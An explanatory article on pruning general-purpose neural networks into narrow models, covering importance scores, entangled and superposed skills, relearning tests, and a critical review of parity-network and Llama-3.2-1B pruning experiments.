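# Pruning general-purpose models into narrow ones, and how entangled skills limit it

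## General models, narrow models and what pruning removes

A general-purpose neural network has many skills stored in one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model, for instance, learns programming, translation, arithmetic and many facts by training to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very broad collection of text. A narrow model handles one such task or a small group of them. One way to make a narrow model is to prune a general one, which means estimating which parts of the trained network matter for a chosen task, called the target task, and removing the rest. Every other skill of the original model is an off-target skill.

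Engineers often prune a network so that it needs less memory, energy and computing time. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, removed 30% of the parameters of ResNet-101, an image classifier, which cut its arithmetic by 40% and its accuracy by 0.02%. The pruned classifier still had to recognise all the original categories. Narrowing a model should allow deeper cuts, because the engineer can also remove whole skills that the narrow model doesn't need, such as home cooking or medical diagnostics in a coding assistant.

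*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds safety reasons for making models narrow. A narrow model may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons, and may be easier to understand or verify. Acting autonomously in the world also takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might be less likely to escape human control. Pruning would still have to be shown to deliver these benefits, and they require more thorough removal than cutting costs does. Some virology knowledge left in the weights matters little to a firm that wants a cheap coding model, but it defeats the purpose if the firm wants a model without that knowledge.

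### Components and ways of removing them

A component is any part of a network that an engineer can remove as a unit. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which hold a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. It starts as the token's initial representation, and each layer then takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back. Because layers add to the stream, the output of an early component can influence any later one, and nothing in the architecture separates the components used for one skill from those used for another.

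Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens in view and adds a mixture of their content to the stream. Feed-forward blocks (also called MLP blocks) work on each token separately and consist of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by its in-weights, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to get a single number, called its activation. It then adds this number back to the stream through its out-weights. Removing a neuron means removing its in-weights, bias and out-weights together.

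Pruning can also remove a dimension of the residual stream, which is one position in the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Michaud and colleagues do this by removing every parameter that takes input from that position or adds output to it, so pruning one dimension removes parameters from every layer. In mixture-of-experts models, pruning can remove a much larger unit, called an expert. Experts are small feed-forward networks; the layers hold many of them, and a router activates only a few per token. Removing an expert means deleting its weights and its entry in the router, which then distributes the tokens among the remaining experts. This saves memory, but the computation per token stays about the same if the router still activates as many experts.

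The models Li and Subramani studied, with roughly two to four billion parameters, each have 234 to 1,188 units if the units are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 if they are individual neurons.

Removing a component can mean several things. Zero-ablation sets its output to zero while the rest of the network runs as usual. Mean-ablation holds the output at its average over some reference data; *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses the average over the model's training text. Physical deletion shrinks the stored matrices by taking the component's weights out of them, and it is the only one of these operations that saves memory. A neuron whose weights are all zero has the same effect as a deleted one, so a researcher can experiment with zeros and delete later. But any further training has to keep those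 weights at zero, or the neuron may become active again.

A component's apparent importance depends on whether it is replaced with zero or with its mean. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which later layers lose information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement value acts as false information and later layers receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate the harm from deletion, they searched for the constant that raises the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that it must complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zeroing did, and 33.0% as much as the mean did. Most of the apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from spoofing. In the experiments in *Extracting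 Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers likewise had to keep more components under zero-ablation to maintain good performance. Retraining after pruning can adapt later layers to the zeros, but the engineer has already used the inflated scores to choose the components.

### Scores and greedy pruning

The direct way to score a component is to remove it and observe the loss on the target task. (The loss is the measure of error that training minimises; in a language model it is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.) Michaud and colleagues define the ablation score of a component $g$ as

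$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{\setminus g})\right]\,\right|$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the model, $\theta_{\setminus g}$ for the same weights with those of $g$ at zero, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over examples of the target task. The sample of text that supplies these examples is the calibration data.

Every ablation score takes a separate pass over the calibration data, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. The attribution score estimates the same quantity without removing anything:

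$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(-\theta_g)\right|$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Removing $g$ sets each of its weights to zero, a step of $-\theta_i$ for weight $i$. Multiplying each slope by its step and summing over the weights of $g$ gives the change in loss that would follow if the slopes stayed constant. The gradient on the calibration data needs to be computed only once for all components. This takes far less computation than ablation, though *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still describes computing and storing gradients as resource-intensive for large models.

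With either score in hand, greedy pruning goes as follows:

1. Score every component on the calibration data.
2. Sort the components from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Remove components from the low end until the model reaches the desired sparsity, the fraction of components removed.
4. If the target task has suffered, train the remaining network on it for a short period. This is recovery training.

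The alternative to a greedy method is to try every combination of components. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) worked with an image network of 4,224 prunable units, where trying every combination would take 2^4,224 evaluations. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on a much smaller case, the 16 filters in the first layer of a toy image classifier. When only a few filters were removed, the best combination was not significantly better than repeatedly removing the single least important filter.

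Because both formulas take an absolute value, a component scores high if removing it changes the loss a lot in either direction. Some components make the target task slightly worse, so removing them would lower the loss. If removing one component lowers the loss by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.1, their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, and greedy pruning removes the second, useful component first. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues got better accuracy from absolute changes than from signed ones, which supports using the absolute value to preserve a task. It is less suited to narrowing, because it makes pruning less likely to remove a component that serves an off-target skill and interferes with the target, even though the engineer would want it removed.

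The attribution score can also underestimate how much a weight matters. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $L(w) = (w-1)^2$, which training has brought to its minimum at $w = 1$. The slope there is $2(w-1) = 0$, so the attribution score is 0, which suggests that removing the weight would not affect the loss. But setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1. The example is artificial, but training pushes networks towards points where the average slope is close to zero.

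In *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early paper on pruning, Le Cun, Denker and Solla avoided the problem by using curvature. Their score is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative of the loss. In the example $h = 2$, and the score exactly matches the true increase of 1 because the loss is a parabola. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues kept the slope, which takes less compute, but took its absolute value for each training example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. Suppose half the examples have their minimum at 0.9 and half at 1.1. At $w = 1$ the individual slopes are 0.2 and −0.2, and the score becomes 0.2, a fifth of the true increase, which is still 1. A score of the wrong size can still be useful for pruning if it ranks components correctly. How well it does so depends on the type of component. In the language model that Michaud and colleagues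 pruned, attribution and ablation scores correlated at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual-stream dimensions (on a logarithmic scale).

Even exact ablation scores can be misleading, because they measure the effect of one removal at a time. If two duplicate neurons can each trigger the correct answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. An engineer who relies on those scores and removes both destroys the skill. Le Cun and colleagues knowingly ignored such interactions when they predicted the damage from deleting many weights by adding up the individual scores. In their network for reading handwritten digits, which had 2,578 free parameters, the prediction held for about the first 800 deletions. After that it increasingly underestimated the damage, partly because the interactions mattered more as deletions accumulated.

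It helps to score the remaining units again after each round of removals, because once one of two duplicate units is gone, the other's score rises from zero to its full value. For this reason, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues removed one unit at a time, and Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues usually removed about 2% of the original filters per round.

### Why skills share components

Rescoring does nothing for a component that two skills both need. Consider a network of four neurons with these ablation scores:

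| Neuron | Score on the target task | Score on the off-target skill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 |

An engineer who prunes by the target column removes C first. This doesn't affect the target task, and the off-target skill loses much of its machinery, but the part in D remains. Removing D as well would eliminate the off-target skill but raise the loss on the target task by about 0.5. No level of sparsity therefore removes the off-target skill completely while fully preserving the target task. Recovery training might teach A and B to take over the work D does for the target task, and D could then be removed too, but only an experiment can show whether this happens.

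A task's circuit is the set of components and connections that carry it out. A skill is nonlocal when its circuit runs through many components instead of a few. Two skills are entangled when they share components, so that removing one completely damages the other. A skill is redundant when the network has spare copies of some of the skill's components, as with the duplicate neurons.

Nonlocality, entanglement and redundancy call for different responses. Even if a nonlocal skill occupies ten thousand neurons, pruning can remove it cleanly when no other skill uses them, given accurate importance scores. Two skills can be entangled through a single shared neuron. Redundancy makes important components look dispensable, and it may also leave a spare copy of an off-target skill after pruning removes the obvious one. The task alone doesn't determine how entangled skills are. In the small networks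 Michaud and colleagues studied, entanglement varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

Gao and colleagues show how to check for redundancy. In one of their models, two attention layers added very similar signals to the same position of the residual stream. Zeroing the later signal raised the loss by 0.004 nats (units of information) per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of what the later layer contributed there was therefore already available from the earlier one.

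There is reason to expect different skills to share neurons, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated features. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this word is a city". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, depending on context. Removing that neuron to get rid of geography also removes something the model uses for programming.

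The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions: red can be (1, 0), blue (0, 1) and purple (1, 1). Deleting the first dimension to remove red would also turn purple into (0, 1), which is blue. In a real network, overlap does little harm in ordinary use, because most features are absent from most inputs and two overlapping features seldom appear together. Rare features are therefore likely to overlap. This is a problem for narrowing, because a specialised skill probably depends on features that are rare in general text.

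Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes it from polysemanticity itself. Michaud and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that the architecture may not favor aligning features with single neurons during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Under either explanation, pruning neurons is difficult because each one holds a piece of several features.

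Li and Subramani measured the sharing more directly, in five language models and six tasks ranging from addition to school science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top tenth by score on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed one task's circuit at a time and tested the model on all the tasks. When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When the components were single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

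Finer components thus separate skills much better, but the neurons that mattered changed from one example to the next. A task's common circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on any one example. Pruning based on a modest sample of calibration data could easily remove neurons that the target task needs on other inputs. The choice of scoring method also matters. For heads and blocks, the circuits that two gradient-based methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks (0.56).

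Tasks may share some components for reasons other than crowding. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani suspect that these do general-purpose work that every task depends on. If so, any narrow model has to keep them.

### Two tests of a pruned model

Pruning has produced a narrow model if the target task survives and the off-target skill is gone. Researchers can check the target task by measuring loss or accuracy on fresh examples, before and after recovery training. Low accuracy on the off-target skill is weak evidence that it is gone, because the weights may still hold most of its circuit, which a little training would repair. A relearning test is stronger. It retrains the pruned model briefly on the off-target skill and compares how fast the skill returns with how fast a network that lacks it learns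 it from scratch.

The methods for this test come largely from research on unlearning, which tries to make trained models lose specified knowledge, usually by further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that a model's outputs alone are weak evidence that knowledge is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Over 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model picked up the language much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised network that had learned to imitate the same oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's pace, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from what its old weights still contained.

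The oracle also supplies a baseline, which relearning tests often lack. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps needed to relearn a skill means little without one. Instead, they retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set, such as the years of unrelated historical events, so any correct answers had to come from the weights. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from the model's initial training. This figure does not carry over directly to pruning, which removes weights instead of adjusting them, but neuron D in the table shows how a pruned network could fail in the same way.

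*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that a model can regain unlearned content through training on harmless data that does not include that content. A few thousand steps of recovery training on the target task might likewise restore an off-target skill that pruning removed, so researchers should measure that skill both right after pruning and again after recovery training.

Failure to relearn a skill can also be misleading, because a badly damaged network learns everything slowly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a relearning attack to 11 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and needed a separate measure of general damage to distinguish real resistance from collapse. Slow relearning in a pruned model is better evidence of removal if the model still performs its target task well and learns other things at a normal rate.

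## Parity networks: pruning two skills apart in a small model

Researchers seldom know exactly which skills a language model has or how those skills depend on each other, so it is hard to tell whether pruning has separated them. Michaud and colleagues therefore began with very small networks and an artificial task in which they had defined every skill themselves. These were the only networks in the study that they tested for an off-target skill after pruning. For a classifier of handwritten digits and a language model for Python code, they measured only performance on the target task.

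### Skills made of parities

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In the sparse parity task, a network receives a string of random bits and has to output the parity of a few of them. The relevant bits are the same in every example, but the network has to learn which they are from the labels alone.

Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. If the label depends on three bits and a network uses only two, the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is the label. Training therefore shows almost no sign of progress until the network uses all the relevant bits. In a 2022 study of the task, Barak and colleagues saw the loss stay level for a while and then drop sharply.

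In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a version of the parity task with many skills. Each example has control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by task bits. The control bit that is on determines which group of task bits counts, so each control bit stands for a separate subtask. Michaud and colleagues proposed that the knowledge of large networks also comes in discrete chunks, which the networks learn in order of how often they are useful. If so, a narrow model needs only some of the chunks, and it makes sense to try to cut out the others.

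The 2025 study used a variant called compositional multitask sparse parity, which changes two of the rules. The groups of task bits cannot overlap, and several control bits can be on at once. The label is then the parity of all the task bits in the selected groups. A subtask is atomic if it has one control bit on and composite if it has several. Its name lists the control bits that are on, so {0} is atomic and {0,1,2} is composite.

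Take an input with three control bits and nine task bits. Suppose that group 0 consists of task bits 1, 4 and 8, group 1 of bits 2, 3 and 9, and group 2 of bits 5, 6 and 7. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0, the control bits determine the label as follows:

| Control bits | Subtask | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | {0} | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | {1} | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
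| 0 0 1 | {2} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | {0,1} | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | {0,1,2} | all nine | 4 | 0 |

The labels for {0} and {1} are both 1, and their parity is also the label for {0,1}. This shortcut always works, because no bit belongs to two groups. A network that has learned the atomic subtasks can therefore solve a composite by combining a few answers it already computes.

But a network could also compute a composite without first computing the atomic answers, because a composite is itself one long parity. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), which studies how networks acquire skills that build on each other, prevents this by combining small parities with NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. With NAND, the order of combination matters. For the inputs 1, 1 and 0, combining the first two and then the third gives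 1, while combining the last two and then the first gives 0. In the parity task of Michaud and colleagues, every order gives the same answer, so you can't tell from the labels alone how a network computes a composite.

### Why start from a general network

The obvious way to get a network that computes only a composite is to train it on that composite alone. Michaud and colleagues tried this with 64 task bits and four groups of four, so that the composite {0,1,2,3} depends on 16 bits. They used small fully connected networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer.

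They first trained networks with two hidden layers on all four atomic subtasks and the composite, using 2,000 examples of each per training step. Of 40 networks with different random seeds, 27 learned the composite within 2×10⁹ examples, usually within 2×10⁸. When they trained on the composite alone, none of 40 networks learned it within 2×10⁹ examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the broad training were composite, so if the limit counts examples of every kind, as it appears to, the networks that failed were trained on five times as many composite examples.

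The number of possible groups gives an idea of the difficulty, with 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Gradient training doesn't try these groups one at a time, but it gets little guidance toward the right one when every incomplete group looks like noise. Michaud and colleagues cite theoretical work by Shoshani and Shamir on the exponential difficulty of learning parities.

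They suggest that in the 27 successful runs, the first hidden layer learns the atomic parities and the second learns the parity of those four results, so the network never has to find 16 bits at once. The effect of depth fits this explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons learned the composite in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because single-layer networks with 361 neurons succeeded in 16 of 40 runs, despite having about as many parameters as the two-layer ones (25,633 against 25,602).

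This account is incomplete, because even single-layer networks, which have no second hidden layer in which to combine the atomic results, did better with broad training than networks trained only on the composite. Broad training must therefore also help in some other way, which the study does not explain.

The additional subtasks were all parts of the composite task, so the networks benefited from learning its prerequisites. The experiment doesn't show that general training is necessary or that unrelated parities would have helped. An engineer with a list of the prerequisites could train on only those. Nobody has such a list for a skill such as programming, but training on a very broad range of text is a way to include the prerequisites without identifying them. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that narrow training works in many domains, such as self-driving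 cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

If networks do build composites from atomic parities, that also limits how narrow a pruned network can become. A network that computes {0,1,2,3} this way must keep most of the machinery for {0}, {1}, {2} and {3}, even if nobody wants those skills on their own. The pruning experiment avoids this problem by trying to remove a skill that the target task does not depend on.

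### Pruning for one composite

The networks in the pruning experiment have six control bits and 18 task bits in groups of three. Michaud and colleagues trained them on eight subtasks in two families, which they call skill trees. One contains {0}, {1}, {2} and their composite {0,1,2}; the other contains {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. The target task is {0,1,2}, and the off-target skill is {3,4,5}.

The six groups of three cover all 18 task bits, so each composite depends on nine bits and shares none with the other. No example has active control bits from both trees. A network could therefore use a separate set of hidden neurons for each tree. Skills in a language model are unlikely to be this independent, so removing one skill cleanly should be easier in the parity task.

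Training does not favor such a division, however, because the loss is equally low wherever the network does its calculations. The researchers trained two-layer networks on all eight subtasks until they converged, then plotted the connections of one network. It was densely connected, with no obvious structure.

They then used 2,000 examples of {0,1,2} to compute an ablation score for every hidden neuron, and pruned greedily. The score doesn't use examples of {3,4,5}, so the method removes the off-target skill only indirectly, by pruning neurons that matter little to {0,1,2}.

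Without retraining, accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly as neurons disappeared. The researchers then gave the pruned networks 1,000 steps of recovery training, with 5,000 examples of {0,1,2} per step, while keeping the removed neurons out. This restored the target task at higher levels of sparsity. For each network they marked the highest sparsity at which recovery training could still bring accuracy on {0,1,2} to 98%. Beyond that line, pruning costs too much of the target task, so it is the natural place to check for {3,4,5}. (Guessing gives 50% accuracy on any parity, so a network without the skill should score about 50%, not zero.)

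### Whether 1,000 steps could teach the task afresh

A network that returns to 98% after recovery training must have kept much of its original mechanism, provided the training is too short to teach the composite task from scratch. With longer training, the network may have relearned the task, and the 98% line would measure only how many neurons the task requires.

Michaud and colleagues state that 1,000 steps on composite examples alone are not enough. Their first experiment is consistent with this, since 40 networks failed to learn a composite from 400 times as many examples as the 5 million used in recovery training. But that composite had 16 relevant bits among 64, which can be chosen in about 490 trillion ways, while this one has nine among 18, which can be chosen in 48,620 ways. The smaller task also has only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible inputs per subtask, so 5 million random examples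 include each input about 19 times on average.

The failure on the large composite therefore does not prove that the small one can't be learned from scratch. A direct control would train a randomly initialized network with as many neurons as the pruned one for the same 1,000 steps on {0,1,2}, but the paper reports no such run. It is still plausible that this network would fail, since nine-bit parities offer no partial credit either, but treating a recovered skill as one that survived pruning depends on that assumption.

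### Traces of the other skill

At the 98% line, the researchers could often still recover some performance on {3,4,5}, so pruning as hard as the target task allowed had disrupted the off-target skill without completely removing it. The two composites were entangled in these networks, even though they shared no task bits.

Michaud and colleagues computed the ablation scores of neurons in an unpruned network separately for each subtask. Some neurons had high scores on most subtasks, including subtasks from different trees, so the overlap might lie in these neurons. They resemble neuron D in the earlier table.

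High scores in both trees don't prove that a neuron carries information about both composites, because of the spoofing effect that Li and Janson described. Setting a neuron to zero could damage both composites even if its activation is nearly the same on every input and so carries no information about either. The partial return of {3,4,5} after pruning is more direct evidence that something useful remained.

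Even then, the surviving parts of {3,4,5} need not all be in shared neurons. Because redundant neurons get low scores, greedy pruning may remove every copy of one that {0,1,2} needs. The target task then fails sooner, and pruning reaches the 98% line while some neurons that serve only {3,4,5} are still in place. A better order would have removed those neurons first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning strategy is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate the skills better. Greedy pruning may therefore have left more of {3,4,5} in place than entanglement alone would force any method to leave.

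The amount left behind varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment with five network widths and five random seeds. Pruning to the 98% line robustly removed {3,4,5} in some networks, but in others {3,4,5} partly came back. The researchers don't give a count of each outcome, but they say they saw entanglement "often" and clean removal "sometimes".

One success or failure at separating two skills is therefore weak evidence about the next network, even if it learns the same kind of task. With networks this small, an engineer could train a dozen and keep the one whose skills separate best, but would need a relearning test to identify it. For a large language model, repeating the original training would be far too expensive.

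### What data brought {3,4,5} back

It is unclear whether Michaud and colleagues ran a true relearning test, with retraining on {3,4,5} itself. They report recovering some performance on {3,4,5} "with a small amount of additional training", but they specify the data only for the recovery of {0,1,2}. The additional training may have used examples of {3,4,5}, or it may have been the same 1,000 steps on {0,1,2}, with accuracy on {3,4,5} measured afterwards.

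In one version of the paper, the caption under the main pruning curves names {0,1,2} as the subtask that partly recovered at the 98% line. This looks like a slip, since the next sentence concludes that pruning had not fully removed {3,4,5}. In another version, Michaud and colleagues name {3,4,5} instead, which agrees with the main text and with the caption for the full set of networks. Even with the corrected wording, it is unclear what data brought that skill back.

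How much the experiment shows depends on which data the retraining used. If it used {3,4,5}, this was a proper relearning test, though it lacked a fresh network as a baseline. If it used only {0,1,2}, the partial return of {3,4,5} is more striking, because repairing one skill would also have partly repaired the other. But a failure to return would mean much less, since nobody would have tried to teach the skill again. The researchers describe some networks as having "robustly" unlearned {3,4,5}, which fits the first reading better. According to the instructions with their code (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, *ejmichaud/narrow*), these curves come from a script called trainprunesave.py, so a reader would have to look there for the answer.

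### Group lasso

Since ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its skills in separate neurons, Michaud and colleagues next added one. Before pruning, they trained the networks further on {0,1,2} with a group lasso penalty on the weights:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here $g$ runs over the hidden neurons, and $i$ over all the weights that belong to a neuron. The square root gives the overall size of one neuron's weights, and the penalty adds up these sizes. Training then minimises

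$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)\right]+\lambda R(\theta)$$

where the average is over examples of {0,1,2} and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The square root makes the penalty favour removing whole neurons. Suppose one neuron has the weights 3 and 4 and another has only zeros. Their sizes are 5 and 0, so the penalty is 5. If the same total of squared weights, 25, were divided equally between the two neurons, each would have a size of about 3.54, and the penalty would be about 7.07. The penalty is therefore lower when the weights are concentrated in one neuron. The more common penalty, on the squared weights, would be 25 in both cases.

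Group lasso also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero with the same total strength $\lambda$ however small they get, because its push on each weight $\theta_i$ is $\lambda\theta_i$ divided by the norm of the neuron's weights. A squared penalty pushes less as the weights shrink, so they get smaller without quite reaching zero. Under group lasso, a neuron shrinks to practically nothing unless it lowers the loss on {0,1,2} enough to offset the constant push.

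If a neuron serves both composites, pruning must either keep or remove the whole neuron. This training can instead preserve the weights needed for {0,1,2} and shrink those that connect the neuron to the task bits of {3,4,5}, because those add to the penalty without helping the target task. It can also move the computation for {0,1,2} into fewer neurons. Michaud and colleagues hoped the training would clear away circuitry irrelevant to {0,1,2} and make the rest easier to prune.

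They set $\lambda$ to 10⁻³ and trained for 10,000 steps, each with 2,000 examples of {0,1,2}. A plot of the weights afterwards showed that dense connections had become sparse. They then recomputed the ablation scores and pruned as before. They could now prune more of the network before it lost {0,1,2}, and they could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of sparsity.

"Any level" includes low sparsity, where pruning has removed almost nothing, so the network must have lost the off-target skill during the penalised training, before pruning began. Pruning still made the network smaller, but the training had already made it narrow.

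The published curves for this result come from one network, a suitable choice because {3,4,5} had partly survived ordinary pruning there. The paper's description of the compute used indicates that the researchers applied the penalty across all the widths and seeds, but the additional curves show the networks only before the penalty was applied. Because those networks differed so much, it would be useful to know whether the penalty worked equally well on all of them.

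### The penalty or the longer training

Besides the penalty, the networks trained with group lasso also had 10,000 extra steps, or 20 million examples, on {0,1,2} alone before pruning. Recovery training lasted a tenth as many steps and used a quarter as many examples. Neural networks often lose skills that further training does not exercise (catastrophic forgetting), so the long narrow training might have erased {3,4,5} even without the penalty.

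A simple control would be to run the same 10,000 steps with $\lambda$ at zero, then prune and retrain in the same way. If {3,4,5} came back, that would show that the penalty had removed it. If it did not, narrow training would be enough to remove the skill, and the penalty would mainly help to make the network smaller. *Narrow AI* doesn't report this control. It lists only the original training, pruning, group lasso training and a second round of pruning. The data released by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark can't fill the gap because it contains only runs with language models.

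There is some reason to think the penalty mattered. The networks had already converged on {0,1,2}, so further training on it had few errors left to correct and little cause to change neurons that only {3,4,5} used. The penalty acts on every neuron at every step, however good the network already is. It is also hard to see why narrow training alone would have made dense connections sparse. But Adam, the training algorithm in the first experiment, rescales its steps, so even small gradients can move the weights a long way over 10,000 steps. Without the control, the experiment shows at most that the penalty and narrow training together removed {3,4,5} where greedy pruning had not.

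How thoroughly it did so depends on the retraining data. If the researchers did retrain on {3,4,5}, their failure to bring it back also helps answer the doubt about recovery training. {3,4,5} is a nine-bit parity like {0,1,2}, so the failure supports the claim that 1,000 steps are too few to teach such a composite afresh. This evidence is imperfect, because a network whose weights a penalty has shrunk may learn more slowly than a new one.

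The test is also a lenient one for unlearning, because composites are very hard to learn from composite examples alone. A network could fail to regain {3,4,5} that way and still be easy to retrain by another route. In the first experiment, adding the atomic subtasks to the training data raised the number of successful networks from 0 to 27 out of 40. Someone who wanted the skill back would likewise train on {3}, {4} and {5} along with {3,4,5}. The study reports neither an attempt to do this nor a measurement of whether the three atomic skills survived the penalty. A stricter relearning test would train the pruned network and a new network of the same size on all four subtasks, and count how many examples each needs to learn the composite.

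## Llama-3.2-1B cut down to predicting Python code

The parity experiments show how two skills can become entangled, but they don't show whether pruning a general model is a more efficient way to get a small model for one task than training a small one. Michaud and colleagues compared these options first on images of handwritten digits and then on Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with 1.23 billion parameters.

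### Even digits

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the target task was to recognise the even ones. The general model was a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, which classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. The researchers tried four ways of getting a much smaller network that reaches 97%:

- Training from scratch starts with a small random network and uses only even digits.
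- Distillation also starts with a small random network (the student), but trains it to imitate the outputs of the general model (the teacher).
- Group lasso pruning trains the general model on even digits with the penalty from the parity experiment, at strengths from 0.001 to 0.008. It removes each neuron as soon as the overall size of its weights falls below 0.05. Once the network is small enough, training continues without the penalty.
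- Attribution pruning is greedy pruning by attribution score, followed by recovery training.

The idea behind distillation is that a teacher's output contains more information than a label. The label for an image gives only the correct digit. A teacher might give the same image a high probability of being a 4 and a small one of being a 9, so the student also learns that this 4 looks a little like a 9. Because a good teacher is usually very confident, these small probabilities are close to zero. Distillation therefore softens them with a temperature $T$:

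$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for answer $i$. Suppose that the raw scores for three answers are 10, 5 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At $T=20$, the value in the digit experiment, they are 42%, 33% and 25%. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

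$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student never receives any of the teacher's weights, whereas a pruned network consists of them.

For each method, Michaud and colleagues plotted the number of neurons in the final network against the number of training examples it took to reach 97%, averaging each point over ten runs. For a network of a given size, both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, especially when the network was relatively large. Heavily pruned networks still reached 97% consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but networks of that size that started from random weights did not.

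The difference at very small sizes is more informative than the number of examples, because that count excludes all the data that trained the general model. A randomly initialized network and a pruned network of the same shape can represent the same functions, so if only the pruned one reaches 97%, its inherited weights probably gave it a starting point from which training could find a good solution. The parity networks that learned a composite task only after broad training had a similar advantage.

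Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. The best approach was often to prune quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy, and then retrain the network without the penalty to recover accuracy.

### What the researchers removed from the language model

Llama-3.2-1B's target task was to predict the next token in Python files from the GitHub Code Dataset. Michaud and colleagues first removed only neurons, in order of their attribution scores. The loss on Python rose quickly even at low sparsity, so the model did not have many neurons it could lose without harming its Python predictions.

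They then removed residual-stream dimensions as well. Every weight in a feed-forward block connects one neuron to one dimension of the stream, and it survives only if both do. If pruning removes half of the neurons and half of the dimensions, a quarter of these weights remain. Weights in the attention heads and the token embeddings depend on the dimensions but not on the neurons. The combinations in the study therefore leave very different amounts of the original network:

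| Neurons removed | Residual dimensions removed | Feed-forward weights left | Attention and embedding weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
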